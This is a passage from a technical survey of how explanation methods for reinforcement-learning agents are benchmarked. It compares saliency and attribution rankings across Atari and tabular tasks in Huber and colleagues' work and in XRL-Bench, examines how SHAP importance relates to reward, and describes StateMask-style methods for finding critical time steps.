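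The Q-value curves needed rescaling because a few states with large Q-values could dominate the average. Huber and colleagues divided each curve by the Q-value of the intact screen, so that every curve ends at 1. They chose this method because it gave the lowest standard deviation in a trial on Pac-Man, although dividing by large numbers shrinks a standard deviation anyway. Dividing by the Q-value also gives more weight to states with small Q-values. An error of 5 points adds 5 to the curve if the intact screen has a Q-value of 1, but only 0.1 if it has a Q-value of 50.

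If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the scores suggests, a rescaled curve that never rises above its endpoint has an area of at most 1. But 22 of the 28 Q-value scores with black fill are above 1, and Occlusion Sensitivity reaches 5.65 on Frostbite. On average, then, the agents often assigned higher Q-values to partly restored screens than to the real ones.

In Pac-Man, for instance, a map could get a high score by restoring the pellets early and the ghosts last, since the agent would see plenty to eat and no danger. Occlusion Sensitivity can produce such an order because it gives a negative score to any ghost that lowers the Q-value. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes, so it would restore an influential ghost early. This may be one reason it came last or second to last on this version of the metric in all four games.

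### Which methods came first

The table gives the best variant in each of the 16 tests, next to the score of random maps, which restore the pixels in a random order.

| Game | Output | Best with black fill | Random maps | Best with random fill | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity, 3.08 | 0.53 | RISE, 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | SARFA, 1.70 | 0.06 | RISE, −0.01 | −0.22 |
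| Breakout | Q-value | LIME (Felzenszwalb), 7.48 | 2.13 | LIME (Quickshift), −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Breakout | Advantage | LIME (SLIC), 0.71 | 0.07 | RISE, 0.85 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity, 5.65 | 0.51 | RISE, 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | SARFA, 1.22 | 0.16 | Noise Sensitivity, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | LIME (SLIC), 1.11 | 0.56 | RISE, −0.39 | −1.10 |
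| Space Invaders | Advantage | SARFA, 0.59 | 0.13 | LIME (Felzenszwalb and SLIC), 0.87 | 0.89 |

The clearest pattern is that, with black fill, SARFA ranked exactly five places higher on the advantage than on the Q-value in every game. On the advantage, it came first in three games and second on Breakout. On the Q-value, it came sixth in those three games and last on Breakout. This is expected from its formula, since SARFA was designed to ignore whatever raises or lowers all the Q-values together.

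The maps show the same thing. Huber and colleagues found that the other methods often highlighted the score display in Pac-Man, but they found no SARFA map that did. The score helps predict how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

Breakout was the exception to most patterns. LIME variants came first in three of the game's four tests, and LIME with SLIC was first or second in all four. The Breakout agent played well, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Space Invaders agent also played well and its results looked more like those of the other games. Breakout also had the largest standard deviations.

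The methods did badly with random fill. Random maps won 35 of the 56 comparisons against variants with random fill, but only 2 of 56 with black fill. On the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all seven variants. This is good evidence that the variants were no help, but not that random maps are better, because they beat the best variant by only 0.02 in each game.

Random maps can do well if the score depends on more than the information in the restored pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tests random masks on image classifiers and finds that the unfamiliar look of an altered image also affects such scores. Some of the Atari agents gave strongly negative values to a screen containing only fill, so part of an insertion score may reflect how quickly the screen stops looking unfamiliar.

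The rankings of the seven variants also agree more across the four games with black fill than with random fill. With black fill, Kendall's W is 0.77 for the Q-value and 0.59 for the advantage. With random fill, it is 0.32 and 0.27. A ranking from one game is therefore some guide to the ranking in another if the fill is black, but a poor guide if it is random.

### Changing only the fill

Pac-Man's Q-value shows how much the fill matters. Both halves of this table use the same agent, 1,000 states and saliency maps. The ± figures are standard deviations.

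| Variant | Random fill | Rank | Black fill | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1.10 ± 2.0 | 1 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 5 | 16 |
| SARFA | 0.76 ± 1.2 | 2 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 6 | 16 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.75 ± 0.7 | 3 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 7 | 16 |
| LIME (Quickshift) | 0.67 ± 1.1 | 4 | 2.49 ± 4.7 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 0.62 ± 1.1 | 5 | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 0.54 ± 1.3 | 6 | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 1 | 25 |
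| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 0.46 ± 0.7 | 7 | 2.83 ± 5.3 | 2 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 100, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 100 / (7 × 48) = −0.79

The three LIME variants are closely related, so counting them separately slightly exaggerates the reversal. Averaging their scores into one gives a rho of −0.6 for the remaining five methods.

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 2.0 with random fill and from 0.8 to 5.3 with black, and most exceed the corresponding mean. They measure variation between states, not uncertainty in the mean. For 1,000 independent states, the standard error of the mean would be about 1/32 of the standard deviation, or at most 0.06 with random fill and 0.17 with black. Neighbouring game states are similar, so the true uncertainty is greater.

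Some neighbouring ranks are therefore meaningless, such as those of SARFA and Noise Sensitivity with random fill, which differ by 0.01. The reversal doesn't depend on these ranks, because it comes from two groups of methods changing places. RISE, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity lead with random fill, while Occlusion Sensitivity and the LIME variants lead with black fill. The gap between the groups is 1.46 with black fill but only 0.08 with random fill, so the black-fill order is much more reliable.

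The same calculation for the other games gives the following values of rho.

| Game | Fill changed, Q-value | Fill changed, advantage | Output changed, black fill | Output changed, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.79 | −0.93 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Breakout | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Frostbite | −0.68 | −0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Space Invaders | −0.71 | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.71 |

Changing the fill reversed the order in five of eight cases, while changing the output usually left the rankings in weak positive agreement. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ranking, because the fill is a technical choice that most readers of a benchmark would hardly notice, whereas different outputs correspond to different questions about the agent.

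### Why a matching fill helps

Occlusion Sensitivity covered pixels with black patches in the main experiment, and it did well when the metric also used black. For example, an empty corridor in Pac-Man is already black, so covering it with a black patch changes nothing. The corridor therefore gets a score of 0, and the metric restores it near the end. The delay doesn't matter with black fill, because the corridor looks right from the start. With random fill, the corridor stays full of noise until the last steps, so the agent's input doesn't show that it is empty.

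Huber and colleagues checked the effect by changing the fill in two methods, using grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and a blur for SARFA. They kept the other settings the same.

| Method and output | Metric's fill | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, Q-value, black → grey | Random | 0.54 → 2.98 | −0.72 → −0.83 | 0.56 → 3.54 | −0.70 → 0.07 |
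| Occlusion Sensitivity, Q-value, black → grey | Black | 3.08 → 0.32 | 3.16 → 1.99 | 5.65 → 0.50 | 1.01 → 0.48 |
| SARFA, advantage, black → blur | Random | −0.74 → 1.12 | −0.92 → −0.40 | 0.20 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 1.02 |
| SARFA, advantage, black → blur | Black | 1.70 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.21 | 1.22 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.44 |

On Pac-Man's Q-value, switching from black to grey patches moved Occlusion Sensitivity from sixth place to first with random fill, but from first to last with black fill. Grey patches may suit random fill because random brightnesses average to mid-grey. Averaged over both fills, the two versions score similarly (1.81 for black patches, 1.65 for grey). A slightly different tuning procedure might have selected grey, and the published ranking would then have looked very different.

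Blurred SARFA did better with random fill and worse with black fill in all four games, so blur is not a neutral fill either. The result surprised Huber and colleagues, because blurring is meant to avoid depending on a particular colour.

RISE also fades the hidden areas to black, but it came only fourth or fifth on the Q-value with black fill, so a matching fill doesn't guarantee a high rank. Its tuned grid had 8 × 8 cells, each about ten pixels wide, which may be too coarse to separate small objects.

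*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) also traces contradictory rankings of classifier explanations to the choice of what replaces removed pixels, which affects both the explanation methods and the metrics that remove pixels. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to choose a question before they choose a method. For example, SARFA with black patches suits the question of which objects' presence affected Pac-Man's choice of direction.

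### How reliable an insertion score is

Huber and colleagues used several versions of the metric because of a warning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). In that paper, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested the metrics themselves, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared four saliency methods, including DeepSHAP, and added an edge detector that ignores the network. They replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

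When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method depended on the colours that replaced them. DeepSHAP came first with random colours, and a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came first with the average colour. When the least important pixels were removed first, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector was then one of the two best methods, so a method can evidently score well on this test without any knowledge of the network.

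This is relevant to the Atari benchmark because the insertion metric is the same test in reverse. Restoring the 100 most important pixels produces the same picture as removing all the others. The overlap is only partial, because Tomsett and colleagues removed just the first 100 of 1,024 pixels, which corresponds to the last tenth of an insertion curve.

They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranks the methods across images. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same order and 0 if the orders agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods.

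A method can have the best average and still be a poor choice for a particular image. The same may be true of Atari states, given the large standard deviations, but Huber and colleagues report averages over the 1,000 states, not how often each method scored best. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single classifier and present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. They recommend using several metrics and investigating why they disagree.

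### Four of the methods on other agents

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, later tested LIME, RISE, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA alongside their new method, VisionMask, on six games and simulators. VisionMask trains a second network to draw maps that lead the agent to the same action when it sees only the highlighted pixels. It had the highest insertion score in all six environments, but this is less impressive than it seems because VisionMask's training goal is close to what the insertion metric measures.

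Their robustness score is another metric that matches a method. It measures how much a map changes when the screen changes slightly, and RISE scored best in every test. Zuo and colleagues attribute this result to RISE altering the screen in the same way as the metric. But RISE's maps were also almost uniform, which left them little room to change.

VisionMask needs a fill too, and the best one depended on the metric. On Super Mario Bros, the background colour scored 67.5 on insertion, compared with 51.7 for black. On deletion, where lower is better, black did best with 16.8, compared with 20.4 for the background colour.

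The four older methods ranked differently in different environments. On Ms. Pac-Man, the insertion scores were 45.7 for RISE, 37.7 for LIME, 15.6 for SARFA and 14.2 for Noise Sensitivity. On a motorway driving simulator, they were 25.6 for SARFA, 24.7 for Noise Sensitivity, 23.6 for LIME and 22.1 for RISE. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.8, but the simulator scores are so close that their order may not mean much.

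The Ms. Pac-Man result also contradicts the earlier benchmark. When Huber and colleagues measured the advantage with black fill, SARFA scored 1.70 in this game and RISE scored 0.21. In Zuo and colleagues' test, RISE scored almost three times as high as SARFA. Zuo and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen action, which, like the advantage, doesn't change when the value of every action rises by the same amount. But they used different settings for the methods and an agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO, whose network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, so the two tests have little in common besides the game.

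## Seven attribution methods on six game environments

Huber and colleagues' benchmark used only images and left out the gradient and SHAP methods. *XRL-Bench*, which Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the games company NetEase released in 2024, includes both those methods and tasks in which the state is a table of numbers. They ran seven attribution methods on four tabular tasks, and five of the seven on two Atari games. They invented one of the seven, TabularSHAP. It ranked first on all four tabular tasks by one of their fidelity metrics, but from second to sixth by another.

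### The tasks and the agents

The team trained one agent per task and recorded its decisions.

| Task | State | Actions | Recorded decisions | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 numbers | 52 | 18,889 | Actor-critic |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 219,392 | Deep Q-network |
| Cart Pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 125,228 | Deep Q-network |
| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 | 129,248 | Deep Q-network |
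| Breakout | 84 × 84 pixels, 3 channels | 4 | 3,776 | Deep Q-network |
| Pong | 84 × 84 pixels, 3 channels | 6 | 4,000 | Deep Q-network |

Dunk City Dynasty is NetEase's online basketball game, and its state is represented by 520 numbers describing the six players and the court. It is the only task with an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy directly, along with a separate estimate of future reward that guides training.

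The other methods on the tabular tasks were DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, integrated gradients, SARFA, Noise Sensitivity and TabularLIME, a version of LIME for tables. TabularSHAP and TabularLIME were not used on the image tasks. Every method ran with the default settings of its original implementation. This rules out tuning a method to suit a metric, but defaults chosen for one kind of data may not suit another. For example, *XRL-Bench* describes Noise Sensitivity as blurring the state. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring numbers in a table might be a player's position and the time left on the clock, and it is unclear what blurring those two together would mean.

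### The five metrics

Four of the metrics measure fidelity. Each starts from the order in which an explanation ranks the features:

- **AIM** (accuracy on important features masked) sets the k most important features to zero and records how often the agent still picks the same action. Lower is better.
- **AUM** (accuracy on unimportant features masked) does the same with the k least important features. Higher is better.
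- **PGI** (prediction gap on important feature perturbation) adds a little random noise to the k most important features and measures how far the output for the chosen action moves. Higher is better.
- **PGU** (prediction gap on unimportant feature perturbation) does the same with the k least important features. Lower is better.

In symbols, for a state x, a network f and an explanation e,

PGI(x, f, e, k) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ]

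where x′ is the state after Gaussian noise has changed its top k features, and E averages over many draws of the noise. The final score for each of the four metrics is the area under the curve as k increases. On images, the team computed the curve only at intervals of ten, to save time.

If a method ranked features at random, its top k and bottom k features would both be random sets, so on average its AIM would equal its AUM and its PGI would equal its PGU. A useful explanation should therefore have an AIM below its AUM and a PGI above its PGU. Several of the seven methods fail this check, which can be applied to each method on its own.

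AIM and PGI can also disagree even when the case is clear. If disturbing a feature lowers all the outputs equally, as hiding feature A did for the three-action agent, the action stays the same, so the feature is unimportant under AIM but important under PGI.

The fifth metric, **RIS** (relative input stability), measures how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly, so lower values are better. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state and takes the largest ratio among nearby states.

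### Two rankings of the same explanations

The scores by AIM are as follows, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 (1) | 0.116 (1) | 0.134 (1) | 0.331 (1) | 4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 (5) | 0.188 (2) | 0.377 (4) | 0.542 (2) | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 (3) | 0.203 (3.5) | 0.260 (2) | 0.609 (6) | 14.5 |
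| TabularLIME | 0.215 (2) | 0.323 (5) | 0.613 (7) | 0.559 (3) | 17 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 (4) | 0.203 (3.5) | 0.268 (3) | 0.631 (7) | 17.5 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.364 (7) | 0.382 (6) | 0.556 (5) | 0.584 (4) | 22 |
| SARFA | 0.361 (6) | 0.388 (7) | 0.602 (6) | 0.593 (5) | 24 |

And by PGI:

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularLIME | 0.954 (1) | 6.179 (1) | 0.646 (4) | 3.017 (3) | 9 |
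| Integrated gradients | 0.808 (5) | 5.930 (4) | 0.654 (2) | 3.104 (1) | 12 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 (6) | 5.988 (2) | 0.651 (3) | 2.970 (4) | 15 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 (7) | 5.963 (3) | 0.655 (1) | 2.953 (5) | 16 |
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 (4) | 5.258 (5) | 0.452 (6) | 3.019 (2) | 17 |
| SARFA | 0.952 (2) | 4.953 (6) | 0.503 (5) | 2.598 (6) | 19 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.951 (3) | 4.847 (7) | 0.411 (7) | 2.568 (7) | 24 |

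With seven methods and four tasks, the average rank sum is 16. The squared deviations from it add up to 258.5 for AIM and 140 for PGI, so

W(AIM) = 12 × 258.5 / (16 × 336) = 0.58

W(PGI) = 12 × 140 / (16 × 336) = 0.31

Random orders also produce a W above 0. The Friedman test estimates how often they would produce a W at least as high as the observed one, by comparing m(n − 1)W with a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The statistic is 13.8 for AIM, with a probability of about 0.03, and 7.5 for PGI, with a probability of about 0.28. AUM and PGU both have a W of 0.34, with probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.23. Only AIM shows agreement beyond chance at the usual 5% level. This is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test, because it is the best of four, and the chi-squared approximation is rough with so few tasks.

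Almost all of AIM's advantage comes from TabularSHAP. If the orders were random, the same method would come first on all four tasks only once in 343 times. The W of the other six methods is 0.32 by AIM and 0.37 by PGI, and neither is distinguishable from chance. The benchmark therefore gives some evidence of a consistent winner by AIM, but not of a consistent order below it.

### The task that differs from the rest

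The PGI rankings for Dunk City Dynasty and Cart Pole point in opposite directions. The squared rank differences add up to 92, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 92 / (7 × 48) = −0.64

GradientSHAP is last on one task and first on the other. However, the top four methods on Cart Pole differ by less than 0.01, and treating them as tied weakens rho to −0.37. The top three on Dunk City differ by only 0.003, and treating those as tied as well brings rho back to −0.57. Two random orderings of seven methods would produce a rho at least this far from zero about one time in seven, and this is the most negative of the six pairs of tasks. This pair alone is therefore weak evidence of a true reversal.

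When the methods are ranked by PGI, the rankings for the three tasks with deep Q-networks correlate moderately with one another, with rho between 0.36 and 0.64. The ranking for Dunk City correlates negatively with all three, at −0.14, −0.18 and −0.64. Leaving it out raises W from 0.31 to 0.66.

On Dunk City, the top three methods are TabularLIME, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, which all perturb the input, and the three gradient-based methods come last. On Cart Pole, the gradient-based methods take the top three places.

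Dunk City differs from the other tasks in too many ways to conclude that the ranking depends on the task. Its agent learned with a different algorithm, and an actor-critic policy does not output Q-values, so the f in the formula probably stands for a different quantity. The task also has 520 features instead of 12 or fewer, and 52 actions instead of 2 or 4. Separating these causes would take at least two agents on the same task, one trained with each algorithm. *XRL-Bench* has one agent per task, so even the differences in ranking between the other three tasks could come partly from the particular networks.

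### Does TabularSHAP deserve its first place?

Xiong and colleagues conclude that TabularSHAP is better at selecting important features because it came first in seven of the eight AIM and AUM tests. The count is right, although it beat TabularLIME on Dunk City by only 0.001 in one of them. They describe its PGI and PGU results as average and blame the metrics, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical framework. But setting a feature to zero, as AIM does, is also a perturbation, and usually a larger one than adding a little noise, so the objection, if sound, weakens the AIM results as well.

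The two kinds of metric give opposite results for TabularSHAP on Cart Pole. Its AIM of 0.134 and AUM of 0.960 are close to ideal, but it did worse on PGI and PGU than a random order would have. Its PGI of 0.452 is lower than its PGU of 0.522, so noise in the features it ranks as important moved the network's output less than noise in the rest.

The most likely explanation is that TabularSHAP and AIM both concern actions, while PGI concerns the size of an output. In Cart Pole, a cart near the end of its track is in danger whichever way the agent pushes, so the cart's position could lower both Q-values without changing which way the agent pushes. TabularSHAP would then ignore the position, but a method that ranked it first would score better on PGI. This can't be the whole explanation, because SARFA also ignores changes that all the actions share, yet it came sixth on Cart Pole by AIM.

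Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about other methods. They suggest that TabularLIME came first four times by PGI and PGU because a method does well when it targets the same action as the metric. They attribute the weaker results of SARFA and Noise Sensitivity to the fact that those methods use all the actions. If they are right, every ranking in the benchmark partly reflects how well the methods match the metric. The problem also occurs outside research on agents. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that existing definitions of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

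The scoring rules also favoured five of the seven methods. A feature can have a large negative score because it counted against the chosen action, and it's debatable whether such a feature is important. The team therefore ordered the features both by score and by the size of the score regardless of sign, and kept whichever result was better. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity give only positive scores, so the two orders are identical for them and only the other five methods could benefit from the choice. The paper doesn't report the two results separately, so readers can't tell how much this changed the ranking.

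*XRL-Bench* tests only zero as the value that replaces a masked feature. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means the pole is upright, so this gives the agent a specific reading rather than hiding the angle. Another value might have produced a different ranking of the methods, as with black and random fills on Atari screens.

TabularSHAP's scores describe decision trees that imitate the agent, so readers need to know how closely the trees match it. *ReShap* (2026), which also explains agents through simpler copies, reports the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. *XRL-Bench* does not report this figure for its trees. TabularSHAP's good AIM scores are indirect evidence that the trees were adequate, because AIM masks the real agent's inputs and a poor copy would probably identify the wrong features.

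### Flappy Bird and the check against a random order

On Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. Xiong and colleagues report that only TabularSHAP could identify the important features under these conditions, because the other six methods had a higher AUM than AIM. Their table shows a higher AIM for all six. DeepSHAP, for instance, has an AIM of 0.542 and an AUM of 0.472, which means that hiding the features it ranked highest disturbed the agent's actions less than hiding the ones it ranked lowest. The results therefore support their conclusion, and the mistake is only in the wording.

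That makes the order of the other six hard to interpret. DeepSHAP came second on Flappy Bird by AIM, ahead of TabularLIME and Noise Sensitivity, but by this comparison all of them did worse than chance. By PGI and PGU, all except SARFA and Noise Sensitivity did better than chance, and integrated gradients came first by PGI.

### The two image tasks

The team concluded that gradient-based methods are much more faithful than perturbation-based ones on Breakout and Pong, and some of the scores support this. On Breakout, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP have PGIs of 1.812, 1.755 and 1.748, well above Noise Sensitivity at 1.370 and SARFA at 1.225. DeepSHAP also has the best AIM on both games.

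Other scores contradict it. SARFA (0.253) and Noise Sensitivity (0.258) came second and third by AIM on Breakout, just ahead of GradientSHAP (0.260) and further ahead of integrated gradients (0.292). They also came second and third by PGI on Pong, where integrated gradients came last after placing first by PGI on Breakout. Rho between the two games is −0.4 by PGI and 0.2 by AIM, though five methods are too few for either value to be reliable.

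Pong is also a poor test under AUM. The five scores lie between 0.148 and 0.169, so the agent rarely kept its action even when the mask covered only pixels rated unimportant. Choosing randomly among six actions would match the original choice about 17% of the time. Blacking out parts of the screen seems to have disrupted this agent's choices regardless of which parts were masked, so AUM could hardly distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

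### Stability and speed

DeepSHAP had the best stability score (RIS) on Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and Pong, integrated gradients on Cart Pole and Breakout, and TabularSHAP on Dunk City. Xiong and colleagues say that gradient-based methods are generally stable, but GradientSHAP came last on both image tasks. On Pong it scored 5.490, compared with 0.044 for DeepSHAP.

The tabular stability rankings have a Kendall's W of 0.44 (Friedman p ≈ 0.10). SARFA shows the variation most clearly, ranking second on Dunk City, third on Flappy Bird, sixth on Cart Pole and last on Lunar Lander.

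Stability is a doubtful goal on its own, because a method that gave every state the same explanation would have a perfect RIS of 0. RIS also becomes very sensitive when attribution scores or features are close to zero, because it uses relative changes. This may be why RIS ranges from 13.7 to 54.7 on Cart Pole, where a good agent keeps most features near zero, compared with 2.6 to 6.4 on Lunar Lander.

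Sometimes an explanation should change abruptly. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Swimmer, in which a simulated robot moves forward by turning two joints back and forth. The SHAP value of one feature, the sideways speed of the robot's tip, jumps from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps. The feature is still important, but the joint has reversed direction, and the SHAP values have to reverse with it because they add up to the difference between the agent's action and its average action.

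The differences in speed are much larger than most of the differences in fidelity. On Dunk City, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME averaged around 10 seconds. On Lunar Lander, every method took less than 0.15 seconds. Training TabularSHAP's trees takes extra time, but only once per agent.

NetEase has used TabularSHAP to debug a bot in its combat game Naraka: Bladepoint. The bot kept attacking twice before using a special skill, while experts attack only once. The explanation of the second attack showed that the game had marked the skill as unavailable, and the engineers found that this was because the interface had failed to register that the bot was on the ground. After they fixed the error, the bot learned the expert sequence. This is better evidence of usefulness than any of the five metrics, but it doesn't help rank the methods, because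 the team doesn't report trying to find the same error with another method.

### Later tests of attributions

The project page for *XRL-Bench* invites contributions, but its leaderboards list only the original methods with their original scores. Newer evaluations use different approaches. Rachum and colleagues cite the benchmark as their example of fidelity testing and propose an evaluation based on repairing broken agents instead. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses an agent in an open-world game and a language model as evaluator. It tests whether an explanation captures what this particular agent does or only gives plausible information about the game.

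*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) comes closer to rerunning the fidelity tests, using agents that plan delivery routes. It compares plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on. Disturbing the stop that plain gradients ranked highest changed the agent's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. The three methods' results on this test, averaged over six versions of the agent, were within 0.02 of one another, but the methods highlighted different types of feature.

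The three gradient-based methods in *XRL-Bench* also tend to score close together. On Lunar Lander, their PGIs are between 5.930 and 5.988. Their order within the group may mean little, but their explanations can still differ even when their fidelity scores are nearly equal.

### Do high scores mark the features an agent needs?

All the fidelity metrics in *XRL-Bench* cover only a single decision, whereas the usual test for agents, according to Cheng and colleagues, measures the fall in performance. The two tests can produce different results because a feature may change many actions without affecting the outcome, or change one action that decides it.

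Engelhardt and colleagues measured how closely the two are related. They used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit like LIME's. Their agents controlled a lunar lander and five simulated robots. The actions were sets of continuous numbers, such as the force at each joint, so every feature had a separate SHAP value for every part of the action. They combined these into one importance score per feature j:

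FIⱼ = (1/A) Σᵢ mean|φⱼ,ᵢ| / σᵢ

Here A is the number of parts in the action, φⱼ,ᵢ is the feature's SHAP value for part i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that part. Dividing by σᵢ stops a joint with a wide range of forces from dominating the average.

They first checked how many background states KernelSHAP needs to fill in the hidden features. As few as five gave errors well below the normal spread of the SHAP values, and cluster centres worked better than randomly chosen states. They measured these errors against KernelSHAP with 1,000 background states, so the result shows that the estimates settle quickly but doesn't show whether they are faithful.

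The main test replaced one feature at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the importance scores reflect what the agent needs, hiding a more important feature should result in a lower total reward, so the scores should correlate negatively with reward.

| Task | Features | Parts of the action | Correlation between importance and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
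| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

The correlation is clear in five of the six tasks, but in HalfCheetah and Ant the importance scores account for only about 30% of the variation in reward. Many features with low scores mattered more than features with high ones.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception because hiding any one of its 11 features ruined the agent's performance to nearly the same degree. The team then trained new Hopper agents that each lacked one feature. For 8 of the 11 features, the new agents scored around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. Most of the features were therefore essential to the original agent but not to the task.

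Videos of the worst cases suggest why a low importance score can be misleading. When hiding a supposedly unimportant feature led to a very low reward, the robot had usually fallen over or entered a state that ended the episode. SHAP values measure how much a feature changes the action, and in a precarious position a small change is enough to cause a fall. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such breakdowns are more likely in unstable tasks such as Hopper than in Swimmer, where the robot can't fall. They also suggest that SHAP may fail to handle interactions between features. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone did little harm.

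They found that the same importance score can be a good guide to performance in one task and useless in another, but they tested only one method, so we can't tell whether another would have predicted the falls. Using SHAP to divide up an episode's total reward would address the problem more directly, but they leave this to future work because it needs much more computation. The outcome scores in Beechey and colleagues' framework do this.

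## Comparisons of methods that pick out decisive moments

Engelhardt and colleagues showed that a feature can have little influence on each of a robot's actions and still decide whether the robot falls. Another group of methods starts from the result of an episode and scores each time step by how strongly the agent's action affected the total reward. Most papers that compare these methods also introduce a new one and rank it first. Their rankings of the other methods are much less consistent.

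### How the methods score a time step

The simplest methods use the agent's own estimates. Value-max scores each step by its state-value. LazyMDP, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *StateMask*, uses the gap between the largest Q-value and the average one. With a plain average, this gap is the advantage that Huber and colleagues measured, so it is 3.55 at the fork in the path and 0 on later steps, where the agent has no choice. Lighting the lamp over the fork raises the state-value but leaves the gap unchanged, so value-max would score the moment far higher even though the agent's choice matters no more than before.

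Three other methods learn from recorded episodes. EDGE fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the relationship between states and final rewards, and explains the policy as a whole. AIRS trains a neural network to estimate how much each state contributed to the reward of a single episode. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep State Identifier, which needs only the video frames and the total reward. One network learns to predict the reward from the frames, and a second gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training favors weights that are small overall and that let the first network predict the reward from the weighted frames but not from what is left.

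None of the three methods changes an action to see what happens, so they may pick out moments when it is too late to affect the outcome. For example, a Pong frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle perfectly predicts the lost point. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues add that these methods depend on the quality of the recordings and have trouble with states that the recordings don't contain.

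StateMask does change actions. At every step, a mask network looks at the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. Training tries to minimize

|η(masked agent) − η(agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone. A mask that never interfered would achieve a difference of 0 and explain nothing, so the full objective also includes a bonus for masking. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless set the weight of this bonus to zero in five of their ten games.

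The absolute value makes training unstable, because the masked agent's reward can swing between too low and too high. The method therefore aims to keep each new masked agent's reward at least as close to the original agent's as the previous one was. If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent 6, the next masked agent should earn between 6 and 14. After training, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% in the worst game.

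### Acting at random and rerunning the episode

The usual fidelity test comes from the EDGE paper. The tester takes a recorded episode and finds the longest unbroken run of steps among those that the explanation ranks highest, such as the top 10%. The tester replays the agent's original actions up to the start of the run, substitutes random actions until the run ends, and then lets the agent finish the episode. The score is

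F = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. Higher scores are better.

One-step tests, including the insertion metric, measure only the network's output for a single state. The rerun continues to the end of the episode, so its result also reflects delayed damage and any recovery by the agent. In Pong, random moves while the ball is moving away change the agent's actions but rarely the result, because the paddle has time to return. In StarCraft II, StateMask ranked the first building orders among the most important steps, although the battle they help to win comes much later.

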